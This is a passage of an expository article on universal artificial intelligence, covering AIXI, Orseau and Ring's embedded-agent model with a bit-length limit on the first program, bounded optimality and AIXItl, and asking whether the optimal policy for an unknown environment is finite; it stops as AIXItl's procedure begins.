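# Length limits on agent programs, and whether the best policy for an unknown environment is finite

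## Agents, environments and four meanings of a finite policy

In the mathematical theory of artificial agents, a policy is a rule that gives an agent's next action for every possible course of events so far. The theory defines a best policy for an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its environment, but no computer could run it. One response is a length limit, which caps the number of bits in the agent's initial program so that there are only finitely many programs to choose from. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, include such a limit in their definition of the best agent, on the grounds that the best policy for an unknown environment might otherwise be infinitely long. Whether it would be depends a good deal on how a policy's length is defined. The definitions needed to settle this come from universal artificial intelligence, which the computer scientist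 Marcus Hutter began developing around 2000.

### The agent and its environment

At each time step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy maps every history to a next action. An environment maps every history and action to a probability for each possible next percept.

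Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), defines a policy as a function that assigns an action to every history, and does not require that a machine could compute it. In Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), a policy is a program. The agent and environment are two Turing machines (idealised computers with unlimited tape for memory), each with a private work tape and a tape on which it writes for the other to read. Programs are finite strings, so they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. There are too many functions from histories to actions to number in this way, so almost all policies in the thesis's sense have no program.

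Both pictures separate the agent from the environment. Orseau and Ring are interested in embedded agents, which are part of an environment that computes them and can change them. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that the separation is accurate for a chess program but often false for agents in the real world. It keeps the separation because decision theory for embedded agents is still underdeveloped.

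For example, suppose an agent guesses the next bit of a stream at each step, then sees the actual bit and gets a reward of 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. Its guesses don't affect the stream. If the bits come from a biased coin that gives 1 with probability 0.7, the policy "always guess 1" has an average reward of 0.7 per step, the highest possible. The policy "guess the more common bit so far", which guesses 1 in a tie, averages 0.7 on the first step and 0.58 on the second, where it repeats the first bit. It averages 0.664 on the third step, and its average reward per step approaches 0.7 as it sees more bits.

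To compare policies over an endless run one needs a single number for each. The plain sum of the rewards will not do, since it may be infinite. The usual remedy is discounting: later rewards get smaller weights $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \ldots$ whose sum $\Gamma$ is finite. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ is then

$$V_\nu^\pi = \frac{1}{\Gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma_t r_t\right]$$

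where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi$ is the average over the histories that $\pi$ and $\nu$ produce together. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, dividing by $\Gamma$ puts the value in the same range. With the bent coin, "always guess 1" has value 0.7 under any discount.

In other environments, which policy is better depends on the discount, so "the best policy" always means the best for a particular discount. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) compares an agent that earns 0.5 at every step with one that explores for 90 steps at an average of 0.1 and earns 1 at every step after that. The first agent leads by 50 to 19 in total reward after 100 steps, but trails by 500 to 919 after 1,000. Under geometric discounting, where each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, the explorer has the higher value only if that fraction exceeds about 0.991.

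A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. It is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the best possible, where ε is some small positive number. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* uses stricter definitions, which require the policy to be optimal, or within ε of optimal, after every history and not just at the start. For exact optimality the difference is slight, because a policy with the best possible value at the start also acts optimally after every history it can reach. A policy that is only within ε of optimal at the start can fall short by much more than ε later.

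An optimal policy does not always exist. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, describe an environment in which the agent can collect its reward at any step, and the reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. They use it to show how a short-sighted planner postpones forever. Without discounting, this environment has no optimal policy, because waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. If a reward instead counts for 0.9 as much as the same reward one step earlier, the best time to collect is the third step.

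By the standard existence result, every environment has an optimal policy that never randomises if the sets of actions and percepts are finite, rewards are bounded and the discount weights have a finite sum. In Lattimore and Hutter's proof, two policies are close if they agree on all histories up to some late step. Because actions and percepts are finite in number, there are only finitely many ways to behave up to any given step, so any infinite list of policies contains a sublist that converges, step by step, to a limiting policy. Close policies also have nearly equal values, because the discount leaves little weight on the late steps where they differ. A list of policies whose values approach the highest possible value therefore has a sublist that converges to a policy attaining that value.

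If the action or observation sets are infinite, there may be ε-optimal policies but no optimal one. If the discount weights have an infinite sum and the environment's rewards do not shrink toward zero on their own, even ε-optimal policies may not exist. The proof shows that some function from histories to actions is optimal, but it does not show whether a program can compute that function.

### Averaging over the environments one might be in

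If an agent knows its environment, it can follow a policy that is optimal there, but otherwise it needs some way to weigh the possibilities. Legg gives the example of a coin that is either fair, double-headed or double-tailed, each with weight one third. After four heads in a row, Bayes' rule puts 16/17 of the weight on the double-headed coin and 1/17 on the fair one, so the probability of a fifth head is 33/34. This forecast is a mixture, meaning a weighted average of what each hypothesis predicts, and the weights change with the data.

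Equal weights are a natural choice for three hypotheses, but they are impossible for infinitely many, since equal positive weights would add up to infinity. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff found weights that work for every hypothesis a computer can express. They come from feeding random bits, as a program, to a universal computer, which can run any program. A particular program of $n$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-n}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. Legg illustrates this with a one-line C program that prints 1s forever. A program for the digits of π would be at least ten times as long, so the stream of 1s starts with far more weight.

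The reference machine is the universal computer used to measure program lengths. An object's description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it on that machine. Switching to another reference machine changes description lengths by a bounded number of bits, roughly the length of an interpreter that lets one machine run the other's programs. The bound is the same for every object but need not be small, and a 100-bit interpreter can shift a weight by a factor of $2^{100}$. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) remark in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that theorists often treat the choice of machine as irrelevant, but that it may well matter in practice. The choice also matters for length limits, because a limit in bits is defined only relative to a particular machine.

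No program can compute the description length of every object. One can keep finding shorter programs for an object, but some of the even shorter candidates keep running without producing an answer, and there is no general way to tell whether they ever will.

Solomonoff's weights work very well for pure prediction. If a computable source generates the stream, the expected sum of the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities, over the whole endless stream, is at most about 0.35 times the source's description length in bits. For a 100-bit source, the bound is about 35. The bent coin is a computable source if its bias is a computable number, as 0.7 is, so Solomonoff's predictor soon gives forecasts close to 0.7, even though it starts with no information about coins.

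Hutter extended the idea from streams to environments that respond to actions. His class contains every environment whose probabilities some program can approximate from below, including all the computable ones. A program can list the whole class. Each environment $\nu$ gets the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is its description length, and the weighted average of the environments is the universal mixture, written $\xi$. The mixture behaves like an environment itself, since it gives a probability for each percept after any history and action. A policy's value in $\xi$ is the average of its values in the separate environments, with the same weights.

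AIXI is Hutter's name for a policy with the highest value in $\xi$, written $\arg\max_\pi V_\xi^\pi$. Such a policy exists if the sets of actions and percepts are finite, rewards are bounded and the discount is summable. There can be several, because two actions may tie for best. A different reference machine gives a different mixture, and so possibly a different AIXI.

"Best for an unknown environment" therefore means best on average, under weights that favour simple environments. Legg retells an example of Hutter's that shows why it could hardly mean best in each environment separately. An agent must choose between two unmarked doors, one leading to lasting reward and the other to none, and it cannot go back. In a second environment the doors are swapped. No agent can match the best policy in both environments, so even AIXI has to guess.

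The same average can be used to rank all policies. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by how well it does across all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) restates a policy's Legg-Hutter score as its value in the universal mixture, for a fixed reference machine. AIXI has the highest score by construction. Genewein and colleagues still use the score in 2026 to mark the theoretical upper end of machine intelligence, but note that neither AIXI nor the score is computable.

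### Table, memory, program, definition

Suppose the agent in the bit-guessing game knows that the stream comes from a coin but not what the coin's bias is, and considers every bias equally likely at the start. After $n$ bits of which $k$ were 1s, the probability that the next bit is a 1 is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. This exceeds one half exactly when 1s have been more common than 0s so far. Since guesses do not affect the stream, it is optimal to guess whichever bit has been more common so far. The environment is at least modestly unknown, so we can ask whether this optimal policy for it is finite.

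The rule of guessing the more common bit so far is not finite as a table of responses. A table has one row for each history, and in this game a row need only list the bits so far, because the agent's own guesses follow from its policy. A game of ten guesses needs 1,023 rows, one of twenty needs 1,048,575, and an endless game needs infinitely many. A default action with a finite list of exceptions is enough for "always guess 1", where the list is empty, but not for the more common bit rule, which requires a 0 after infinitely many histories and a 1 after infinitely many others.

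For an agent with a fixed lifetime, however, Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *On the Computability of AIXI* that an optimal policy fits into a finite number of bits, because only finitely many policies differ within a fixed number of steps. This holds even when the environment is the universal mixture. The argument shows that such a policy exists, but doesn't provide a method for finding it.

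Finite memory is a looser requirement than a finite table. The policy "repeat the last bit" has no finite table, yet an agent can follow it by remembering one bit. The policy "guess the more common bit so far" needs a running count of how far the 1s are ahead of the 0s. That lead can grow without limit, and no other way of following the policy works with finite memory. Suppose the agent's memory were in the same state after a lead of 3 as after a lead of 5. Four 0s in a row would turn the leads into −1 and 1, which require different guesses, but the agent couldn't tell them apart. The same argument works for any two leads, so each lead needs its own memory state. The memory needed grows slowly, and a little over twenty bits are enough for the first million steps.

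The rule of choosing the more common bit takes 36 characters in Python, `1 if 2*sum(bits) >= len(bits) else 0`, where `bits` is the list of bits so far. The program stays the same however long the stream runs, and only its working memory grows. A policy is computable if some finite program gives its action for every history after finitely many steps. The length of the policy is then the number of bits in the shortest such program on the reference machine. A limit on the length of the agent's initial program, usually written $l$, restricts this length, not the size of the table or the working memory. A limit of a few hundred bytes would therefore allow this rule even though its table is infinite.

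The loosest requirement is that the policy have a finite definition, meaning a finite piece of mathematical language that picks out exactly one policy. Every program is such a definition, but some definitions describe policies that no program can carry out. If all the programs of the reference machine are numbered, one such policy is "at step $n$, guess 1 if program number $n$ eventually halts, and 0 if it runs forever". This sentence determines every guess, but a program that carried out the policy would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

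AIXI also has a finite definition but, for at least some reference machines, no finite program that computes its actions over an unlimited lifetime. Hutter (2012) notes in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the whole model fits on a single line. Given a reference machine, a discount and a rule for breaking ties, that line determines every action.

Limit computability is a middle case between having a program and having only a definition. A function is limit-computable if some program gives a sequence of provisional answers that eventually settle on the right one, with no signal that they have settled. Leike and Hutter compare this to a procedure that one may stop at any moment for a preliminary answer. The halting policy is limit-computable because a program can guess 0 while program number $n$ is still running and change the guess to 1 if it halts. An agent in the game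 has to guess now, so it cannot wait to see whether the guess will change.

A policy with a finite table can run on finite memory, one with finite memory has a finite program, and a finite program is a finite definition. The reverse implications fail. "Repeat the last bit" needs only finite memory but has an infinite table, the rule of choosing the more common bit has a finite program but needs unbounded memory, and the halting policy has a finite definition but no finite program. Since a length limit counts the bits of a program, the claim that the best policy may have infinite length has to mean that no finite program computes it. A policy with an infinite table or an ever-growing counter can still have a finite program, so neither is a reason for a limit. In which of these senses is the best policy for an unknown environment finite? Where it has no finite program, what difference does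 a length limit make?

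## Orseau and Ring's case for limiting the first program

A machine built exactly to the definition of AIXI would compute forever and never take an action. Orseau and Ring wanted a definition that someone could use to build an agent, and they saw another obstacle in the usual theory, which puts the agent outside its environment, where nothing can damage or reprogram it. They warn that an agent that doesn't recognise that something might alter its memory or its computer may tend toward very risky behaviour. Their paper puts the agent inside the environment in two steps. In the first, the environment can rewrite the agent's code, and in the second, it also runs that code. They introduce the length limit only at the end.

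### Code that the environment can rewrite

Orseau and Ring begin with an agent that can rewrite its own program, which nothing else can change. At each step, the agent outputs an action and the policy it will use at the next step, which may be the old policy with the latest observation added. It has a fixed number of computing steps to do this and a fixed number of bits to hold both its program and its working memory. If it exceeds either limit, a default output is used instead. Limits of this kind come from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's notion of bounded optimality, the best an agent can do on a given machine.

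In the next formulation, the agent's code and memory are inside the environment. The agent proposes its next version, and the environment returns the version that will run, which may be the proposal, a damaged copy of it or something different. Programmers who install a new sensor and its code are part of the environment, so the agent can in principle predict their update, whereas AIXI can't predict any such change. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, note that AIXI assumes its future versions will keep maximising expected utility.

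Separate actions and observations are now redundant, because the environment can write what the agent would have observed into the agent's memory and read there what the agent would have done. A history is then just a sequence of proposed and actual versions of the agent.

An environment with access to the code can also treat agents differently. Orseau and Ring point out that for any agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no agent does at least as well as every other in all environments, even in the long run, and "best" has to mean best on average here too. When agent and environment are separate, the standard existence result provides an optimal policy that never randomises, but when they aren't, randomising can become necessary. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) reports a counterexample from a companion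 paper by Orseau and Ring, in which the environment can alter the agent's memory. Every deterministic agent gets 0 forever in this environment, while an agent that picks at random among its $k$ actions gets an expected reward of $1/k$.

An external computer still runs the agent's code to the end and returns the result at once, however much computation that takes. Without a time limit, a billion-year search would delay the agent no more than an immediate answer would.

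### An agent that the environment runs

In the last version, the environment runs the agent's code as part of computing its next state. Orseau and Ring suggest picturing the environment as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which is the agent's. The machine treats this tape like any other working tape, with no special interface and no outside computer. An agent's actions can therefore improve the physical device it runs on as well as its program.

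Let $\pi_1$ be the agent's first program and $\pi_t$ the contents of its memory at step $t$. The environment $\rho$ gives the probability $\rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{1:t-1})$ of each next version, given all the earlier ones. A utility function $u$, with values between 0 and 1, scores the history so far and takes the place of the reward. The value of a history is then

$$V(\pi_{1:t-1}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{1:t-1})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

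For each state the agent might be in next, one takes the discounted utility, adds the value of carrying on from there, and averages the results with the probabilities from $\rho$. Working this through to the end, the value of a first program is the expected discounted sum of utilities in a world that starts with that program in it. The best agent is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^l} V(\pi_1)$$

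where $\Pi^l$ is the set of programs of at most $l$ bits.

The equation no longer contains actions. The only choice left is $\pi_1$, and the environment determines everything after that. Orseau put the problem more plainly in a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. He asked what the best initial setting of the bits would be in a block of memory on some computer in a realistic environment.

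Orseau and Ring allow $\rho$ to be either an accurate model of the real world or a universal mixture. They prefer a universal mixture biased by whatever people know about the world, since nobody is certain what the true environment is. "Nothing is known yet" therefore means that there is no history to learn from before the first step, only the starting weights in $\rho$, which can already reflect knowledge of the world.

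A time limit is no longer necessary, because a program's value already reflects what happens in the world while it runs, including any harm caused by its slowness. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes a game in which computation itself can do harm. An agent faces a box of ten prizes and can easily take one of them. It can get all ten by cracking the box, but this takes a very heavy computation, and the box destroys its contents if a thermometer detects too much heat from the agent. Soares argues that Hutter's set-up can't express this game, because only the agent's actions affect the environment. The embedded model can express it easily, since $\rho$ covers both the thermometer and the processor, and a first program that overheats has a low value. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, thinks the game is a poor objection to AIXI, because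 an approximation of AIXI that controls its own computations would learn from experience what makes it heat up. That may well be right, but it doesn't affect the reason for dropping the time limit.

From the second step on, the environment also determines how much memory the agent has, so the agent may grow far beyond $l$ bits or shrink to nothing. The first program is the only version of the agent that the environment does not produce. The maximisation selects it, and without a limit could select a program of any length. Orseau and Ring justify the limit in one sentence, saying that when nothing is yet known about the environment, "the optimal policy may have infinite length".

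Orseau and Ring call the limit a reasonable parameter for any real-world model, and interpret it as the largest number of bits that "we, as programmers, are ready to use" for the agent's initial policy. It is much less restrictive than the memory limit on their self-rewriting agent, which covers program and working memory at every step. Later readers tie the limit to hardware instead. Hibbard attributes it to the hardware available for the initial program, and Fallenstein and Soares use it to pick out the policies that can run on the machine first used. These readings differ from Orseau and Ring's because the size of a memory chip is a fact about the world that a well-informed designer could have included in $\rho$, while how much code people are ready to write is partly their decision.

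Orseau and Ring illustrate the model with John Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on an endless grid of cells, each live or dead. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The agent might start as a square with sides of $\sqrt{l}$ cells, so its initial state takes $l$ bits. The cells around it may be in any state. Part of the square holds a particular pattern, the agent's "heart". Utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards.

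The danger comes from gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid and can destroy the heart when they hit it. The best first program is the one whose heart is expected to survive longest. If $l$ is large enough to allow it, that program may have to learn about its surroundings and respond in sophisticated ways. The agent does not need to represent the utility function, which appears only in the definition of "best".

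The square also determines only where the agent starts. The agent and its heart may drift away from their original cells, and the boundary between the agent and its surroundings may blur or vanish after a few steps. In the same model, the utility function can even count live cells across the entire grid, in which case $\pi_2$ and its successors cover the whole world, while $\pi_1$ still has only $l$ bits.

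### With the limit and without it

With the limit, a best first program always exists. There are $2^k$ strings of $k$ bits, so the number of strings with at most $l$ bits, counting the empty one, is

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \cdots + 2^l = 2^{l+1} - 1$$

A limit of ten bits allows 2,047 candidates, and a limit of 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte, allows about $10^{2408}$. Some of these strings may not be working programs, which lowers the number. Orseau's plainer version uses a memory block of exactly $l$ bits, which gives $2^l$ candidates. Each candidate has a value, and because there are finitely many candidates, at least one has the highest value. This holds for any $\rho$ and $u$, as long as the discounted sums are finite.

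If $\rho$ is a universal mixture, no program can compute the candidates' exact values to find the best one. Orseau and Ring make a similar point about their self-rewriting agent, whose definition is uncomputable even though the agent itself is computable.

Without a limit, the values of all the finite first programs still have a least upper bound, but because there are infinitely many programs, none may reach it. If one does, and no infinitely long program does better, the optimum is finite, and any limit at least as long as that program would have been harmless. If every finite program does worse than some infinite one, the optimum may be infinite, which is the case that worried Orseau and Ring. There may also be no best program of any length. Orseau and Ring do not prove that the optimum is infinite for any particular $\rho$ and $u$, so the claim needs an example.

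In these examples, length is the number of bits that someone has to place in the world at the start. "A billion live cells in a row" is a short description, but the row itself takes a billion bits, because there is no computer outside the world to unpack the description.

A world much simpler than any in their paper is enough to show that the optimum can be infinite. Its designer knows everything about it, including its rules and the state of every cell, and no step involves chance. If the first program contains $n$ live cells, the utility at every step is $1 - 2^{-n}$. The model permits this, since $u$ may depend on the whole history, including $\pi_1$. If the discount weights add up to 1, the value is $1 - 2^{-n}$ as well, which is 0.5 for one live cell, 0.875 for three and about 0.999 for ten. With a limit of $l$ cells, the best start has all of them alive. Without one, a start with $n$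 live cells always loses to a start with $n+1$, so no finite start is best. A start with infinitely many live cells has value 1 and is optimal, provided the definition admits such starts and counts their utility as 1. (If it counted their utility as 0, there would be no optimum at all.)

So the optimum in this world is infinite for some reason other than ignorance. Ignorance also isn't enough to make an optimum infinite. If utility is 1 whenever the first cell starts out alive and 0 otherwise, a single live cell is optimal no matter how little anyone knows about the rest of the world.

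Uncertainty can still matter, as a version of the heart example shows. Suppose the heart is a two-by-two block of live cells, which never changes in the Game of Life unless something disturbs it. If the surroundings are certain to be empty, these four cells are an optimal start, with value 1. If the surroundings are instead random, and for every finite start there is some chance that they will eventually destroy the heart, then every finite start has a value below 1.

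A larger start can always keep the heart safe for longer, though. Influence spreads across the grid by at most one cell per step, so a margin of $k$ dead cells on every side protects the heart for at least $k$ steps. If each step counts for 0.99 times as much as the one before, a margin of 100 cells guarantees a value of at least 0.63 and requires a square of 202 by 202 cells, or 40,804 bits. A margin of 500 cells guarantees at least 0.99 and takes about a million bits. Only an infinite margin guarantees the full value of 1, because it leaves no surroundings. The optimum is therefore infinite, but it would be four bits long if the designer could be sure that the surroundings were empty.

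In the only published comment on when the limit is needed, Hibbard remarks that it would not be necessary in a finite environment. This is true of any particular finite world, which can hold only so many bits, but the limit can still be needed if the designer doesn't know how large the world is. Suppose the world has $N$ cells with probability $2^{-N}$, any part of the first program that doesn't fit is lost, and utility depends on the surviving live cells as before. A start with one live cell then has an average value of 1/2, one with two has 5/8 and one with three has 21/32. The values keep rising toward 2/3, and no finite start reaches it. The best start for a designer who doesn't know which world is real is therefore infinite, even though every possible world is finite and has a finite best start. To do without the limit, the designer would need to know a bound on the size of the world.

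Orseau and Ring were therefore right that the optimum may be infinite, but their reason covers only some of the cases. In the infinite cases above, the first program can always be made longer, and there is always something to gain from doing so. This can result from lack of knowledge or from the utility function alone.

### A model with very few assumptions

These examples were easy to construct because the model leaves $\rho$ and $u$ almost entirely open. Most critics object to this openness. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) survey several attempts to turn AIXI into an embedded agent, including this model. They grant that it seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions.

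Hibbard had made a more specific version of the complaint a decade earlier. Hibbard saw the framework's strength as its ability to express any way of embedding an agent and any way the agent might change. But because the framework makes no assumptions about observation, it offers no method for working out $\rho$ from what an agent observes, and Hibbard concluded that it can't be the basis of a solution. Soares objects on similar grounds. The model describes the problem people face when they build an embedded agent, but they have to supply a $\rho$ that already contains their beliefs about the world, so the model sheds little light on how an agent could learn about the world it is part of. Soares thinks an account of such learning would have to specify which worlds could contain a given program, how to score the program's learning when the world can interfere with its internals, and how much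 weight to give each world.

Orseau and Ring concede much of this in their conclusion, writing that "we greatly lack insight into $\rho$". They hope the model will help show what information about the universe is missing. One relevant fact is that intelligent patterns can last a long time in our universe, partly thanks to skulls.

In the MIRI interview, Orseau responds to the worry that the essence of agency gets lost if any block of bits can count as an agent. Orseau replies that the traditional framework also allows stones as agents, ones that ignore their inputs and always give the same output. Orseau adds that if an artificial agent can copy itself and spread over many machines, it is hard to say what single thing the agent is. To the complaint that the model is too hard to work with, Orseau answers "don't blame the framework, blame the real world", since the model was meant to be closer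 to reality, not to make theorems easy to prove. Orseau concedes that the traditional separation of agent and environment is quite safe as long as one can treat the agent's skull and brain as unbreakable, unageing and immune to drugs, heat and the like.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that the model describes the wrong problem, but a weaker one to Wyeth and Hutter, who doubt how much one can derive from the model. Their doubt seems justified, at least about the length of the optimum. Some choices of $\rho$ and $u$ make the optimum finite, others make it infinite and others leave no optimum, so no theorem about its length can follow from the framework alone. A proof would need further assumptions about the environment or the utility function, which may be why the claim came without one.

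The alternatives that Wyeth and Hutter favour are more informative. They start from a difficulty that *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains well, which is that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its class. A world that contains a second agent running AIXI therefore falls outside the first agent's class, and guarantees that assume the world is in the class no longer apply. Reflective AIXI deals with this by giving the environments in the class access to a special oracle, which puts AIXI on the same level of computability as those environments. Wyeth and Hutter call this an excellent approach, mainly because a limit-computable oracle of the right kind exists. But they also note a serious limitation, which is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, the assumption that Orseau and Ring set out to remove.

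Wyeth suggests that a complete solution to embedded agency would have to be something like an optimal program for one's physical machine, which is more or less what the 2012 equation defines. Wyeth thinks this is a very demanding goal and instead studies unbounded embedded agents, which may be an easier problem. The risk is that this could produce a "theory of nothing", because every agent inside a computationally bounded universe is itself bounded.

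### Who chooses the first program

The maximisation over first programs takes place outside the world, so the model avoids a well-known difficulty. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) ask what it means for an agent to choose the best action when its choice is part of the world that contains it. They describe a program that chooses between $5 and $10 by searching for proofs about what it would get in each case. Given enough time, it finds a valid proof that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing, so it takes the $5. The proven statement is true only because the program never takes the $10, and an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true in logic.

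In their equation, Orseau and Ring compare complete worlds, each with a different first program, and pick the program from the best world. No program has to reason about things it won't do. How much the chosen program reasons about itself, if at all, depends on what is useful in its environment.

The difficulty returns when an agent inside the world uses the same method to choose its own successor. Fallenstein and Soares study this in a simplified model with one observation and one action, each from a finite set. The model has only finitely many policies, so it needs no length limit. Their agent rewrites itself only if it can prove that the rewrite is at least as good as a fallback plan. Ideally, it could also rely on its successor's proofs, but by Löb's theorem, no consistent theory can prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

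If the agent trusts such proofs anyway, it can put off pressing a button forever, reasoning each time that its successor will either press it or have proved that someone will. If it doesn't trust them, it can't justify even harmless rewrites of itself. One partial remedy is a descending series of theories, each able to prove the next one sound, but an agent that starts seven levels up the series can rewrite itself only seven times. A length limit would not help, because none of these problems depends on the length of programs.

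Orseau and Ring say that genuine choice belongs only to the processes that define the first program, and that these processes, programmers included, are also part of the environment. If $\rho$ described the programmers as well as their machine, it would also determine how many bits they write, leaving nothing to choose or limit. The parameter $l$ is needed because the model still treats the programmers' one decision as free.

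Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, prefer to avoid explicit limits. They find such limits often ad hoc and worry that they reduce the benefits of making agents larger. They also note that the 2012 paper did not consider how an agent should learn with limited capacity. In their model, an agent is a finite part of a world like the Game of Life, and it is constrained simply by being inside that world, which always has more capacity than any agent within it.

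This may be the only constraint needed for learning, but it doesn't replace the limit on the first program. Their world is infinite, so although each agent in it is finite, there is always room for a larger one. Without an upper bound on the agents' size, there may be no best agent.

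## Bounded optimality and AIXItl: limiting length and running time together

One way to limit an agent's size is to fix the computer it runs on. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) propose asking which program would do best on a given machine. Under this standard, which they call bounded optimality, the designer takes the machine's memory and speed as given for the agent's whole life. Orseau and Ring, by contrast, limit only the agent's first program and leave its later size and speed to the environment.

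### The best program for a given machine

The classical standard in economics and philosophy is perfect rationality, which requires an agent to maximise its expected utility at every moment, given what it has observed. Russell and Subramanian object that choosing an action takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments. A weaker standard requires only that the agent eventually return the action that was best when it began to deliberate. A chess program can meet this standard by searching the game to the end before each move, but the search may take $10^{50}$ times longer than its clock allows.

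In their own definition, an architecture $M$ is a fixed interpreter that runs a program for one time step, updates its memory and outputs an action. If the program has not reached a decision by then, the action may be to do nothing. The set $L_M$ contains all the programs that $M$ can run, and it is finite. A designer who is unsure which environment the agent will face gives each environment $E$ a probability $P(E)$. The bounded-optimal program is then

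$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in L_M} \sum_E P(E)\, V(\pi, M, E)$$

where $V$ is the utility of the history that results when $M$ runs $\pi$ in $E$. A slow program scores badly because the history includes whatever happens while it computes. For example, a computer with eight megabytes of program memory has $2^{26}$ bits and can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Few of them play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected results under tournament rules against a given population of grandmasters. Russell and Subramanian add that they are not yet ready to announce which one.

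The proofs concern a simpler kind of agent, which has a set of decision procedures. Each procedure has a running time and a quality, which is the expected reward from following its recommendation. The agent's program runs some of these procedures in a fixed order. When a deadline arrives, the agent acts on the best recommendation it has so far.

Suppose there are three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the agent has exactly ten seconds, the best program is the seven-second procedure alone, with a value of 0.7. If the deadline instead falls at a random moment within the ten seconds, that procedure finishes in time only 30% of the time, and its value drops to 0.21. The five-second procedure alone has a value of 0.25. Running the two-second procedure before it gives

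$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.25$$

which is no improvement, because the agent now earns something from early deadlines but has to wait longer for the better recommendation. No other sequence does better. Russell and Subramanian give an algorithm that finds the best sequence for any distribution of deadlines. They also simulated a mail sorter that reads postcodes with a choice of 40 neural networks, the slower ones more accurate. At the best rate of incoming letters, the optimal sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

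### Why the optimum fits on the machine

As with Orseau and Ring's limit, there are finitely many candidates, so one of them is best, and it can't be longer than the machine's memory. This is true for any probabilities $P$, so not knowing the environment can't make the best program infinitely long. Orseau and Ring note that the definition is easy to extend to Solomonoff's universal weights, and the best program would still fit in memory.

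The existence of a best program here depends on $L_M$ being finite. Russell and Subramanian prove that adding a better procedure to the end of a sequence never lowers its value. If the designer had an endless supply of ever better and slower procedures, and the deadline could come arbitrarily late, each addition would raise the value. No finite program would then be best, even though the designer knows the exact distribution of deadlines.

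A limit on computing time per step would not be enough either. The halting policy guesses at step $n$ whether program number $n$ halts. No finite program computes this policy, but an infinitely long program could store the answers on its tape, one per cell, and read one cell per step. If the stream to be guessed consisted of exactly these answers, this program would be optimal and would need very little time per guess.

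The drawback of fixing the machine is that the answer applies only to that machine. With twice the memory, the best program may be longer, and the definition gives no indication of whether its length would ever level off. Russell and Subramanian also suspect that strict bounded optimality is too demanding to allow many general results. They compare it to the theory of algorithms, which treats a constant factor in speed as unimportant. Their weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, does the same. A program $\pi$ meets it if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that

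$$V^*(\pi, kM, n) \ge V^*(\pi', M, n)$$

for every rival program $\pi'$ and every $n$ above $n_0$. Here $kM$ is the machine $M$ made $k$ times faster, and $V^*(\pi, M, n)$ is the program's lowest value in any environment of complexity $n$. Another version gives $\pi$ a machine with $k$ times the memory instead.

A designer can meet the weaker standard without knowing the distribution of deadlines. The designer builds a program that runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best ones for two, four and eight seconds. With the three procedures above, it runs nothing for the one-second deadline, then the two-second procedure twice, then the seven-second one. On a machine four times as fast, the whole sequence takes 2.75 seconds. Its value with the random ten-second deadline is about 0.55, compared with 0.25 for the best program on the original machine.

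### How AIXItl chooses an action

Hutter introduced AIXItl as a computable version of AIXI. It is limited to candidate programs that are at most $l$ bits long and use at most $t$ computing steps per time step.

Hutter first considers limiting the environment models, averaging only over those that are short and quick to compute. The resulting agent still plans by brute force, and Hutter expects it to outperform only other brute-force planners with similar limits. Such planners play chess very poorly at any reasonable speed. AIXItl therefore limits the length and running time of policies instead, and a policy can choose actions by any method that fits within those limits.

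Ideally, AIXItl would follow the candidate program with the highest expected future reward under the universal mixture $\xi$, but no program can compute this reward exactly. Each candidate therefore outputs an action and a rating, which estimates the reward to expect if that candidate were in control from then on. If any rating were allowed, a program that always output an enormous one would be chosen every time, so AIXItl admits a program only if there is a proof that its rating never exceeds its true expected reward under $\xi$, whatever the history.

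The procedure is as follows:

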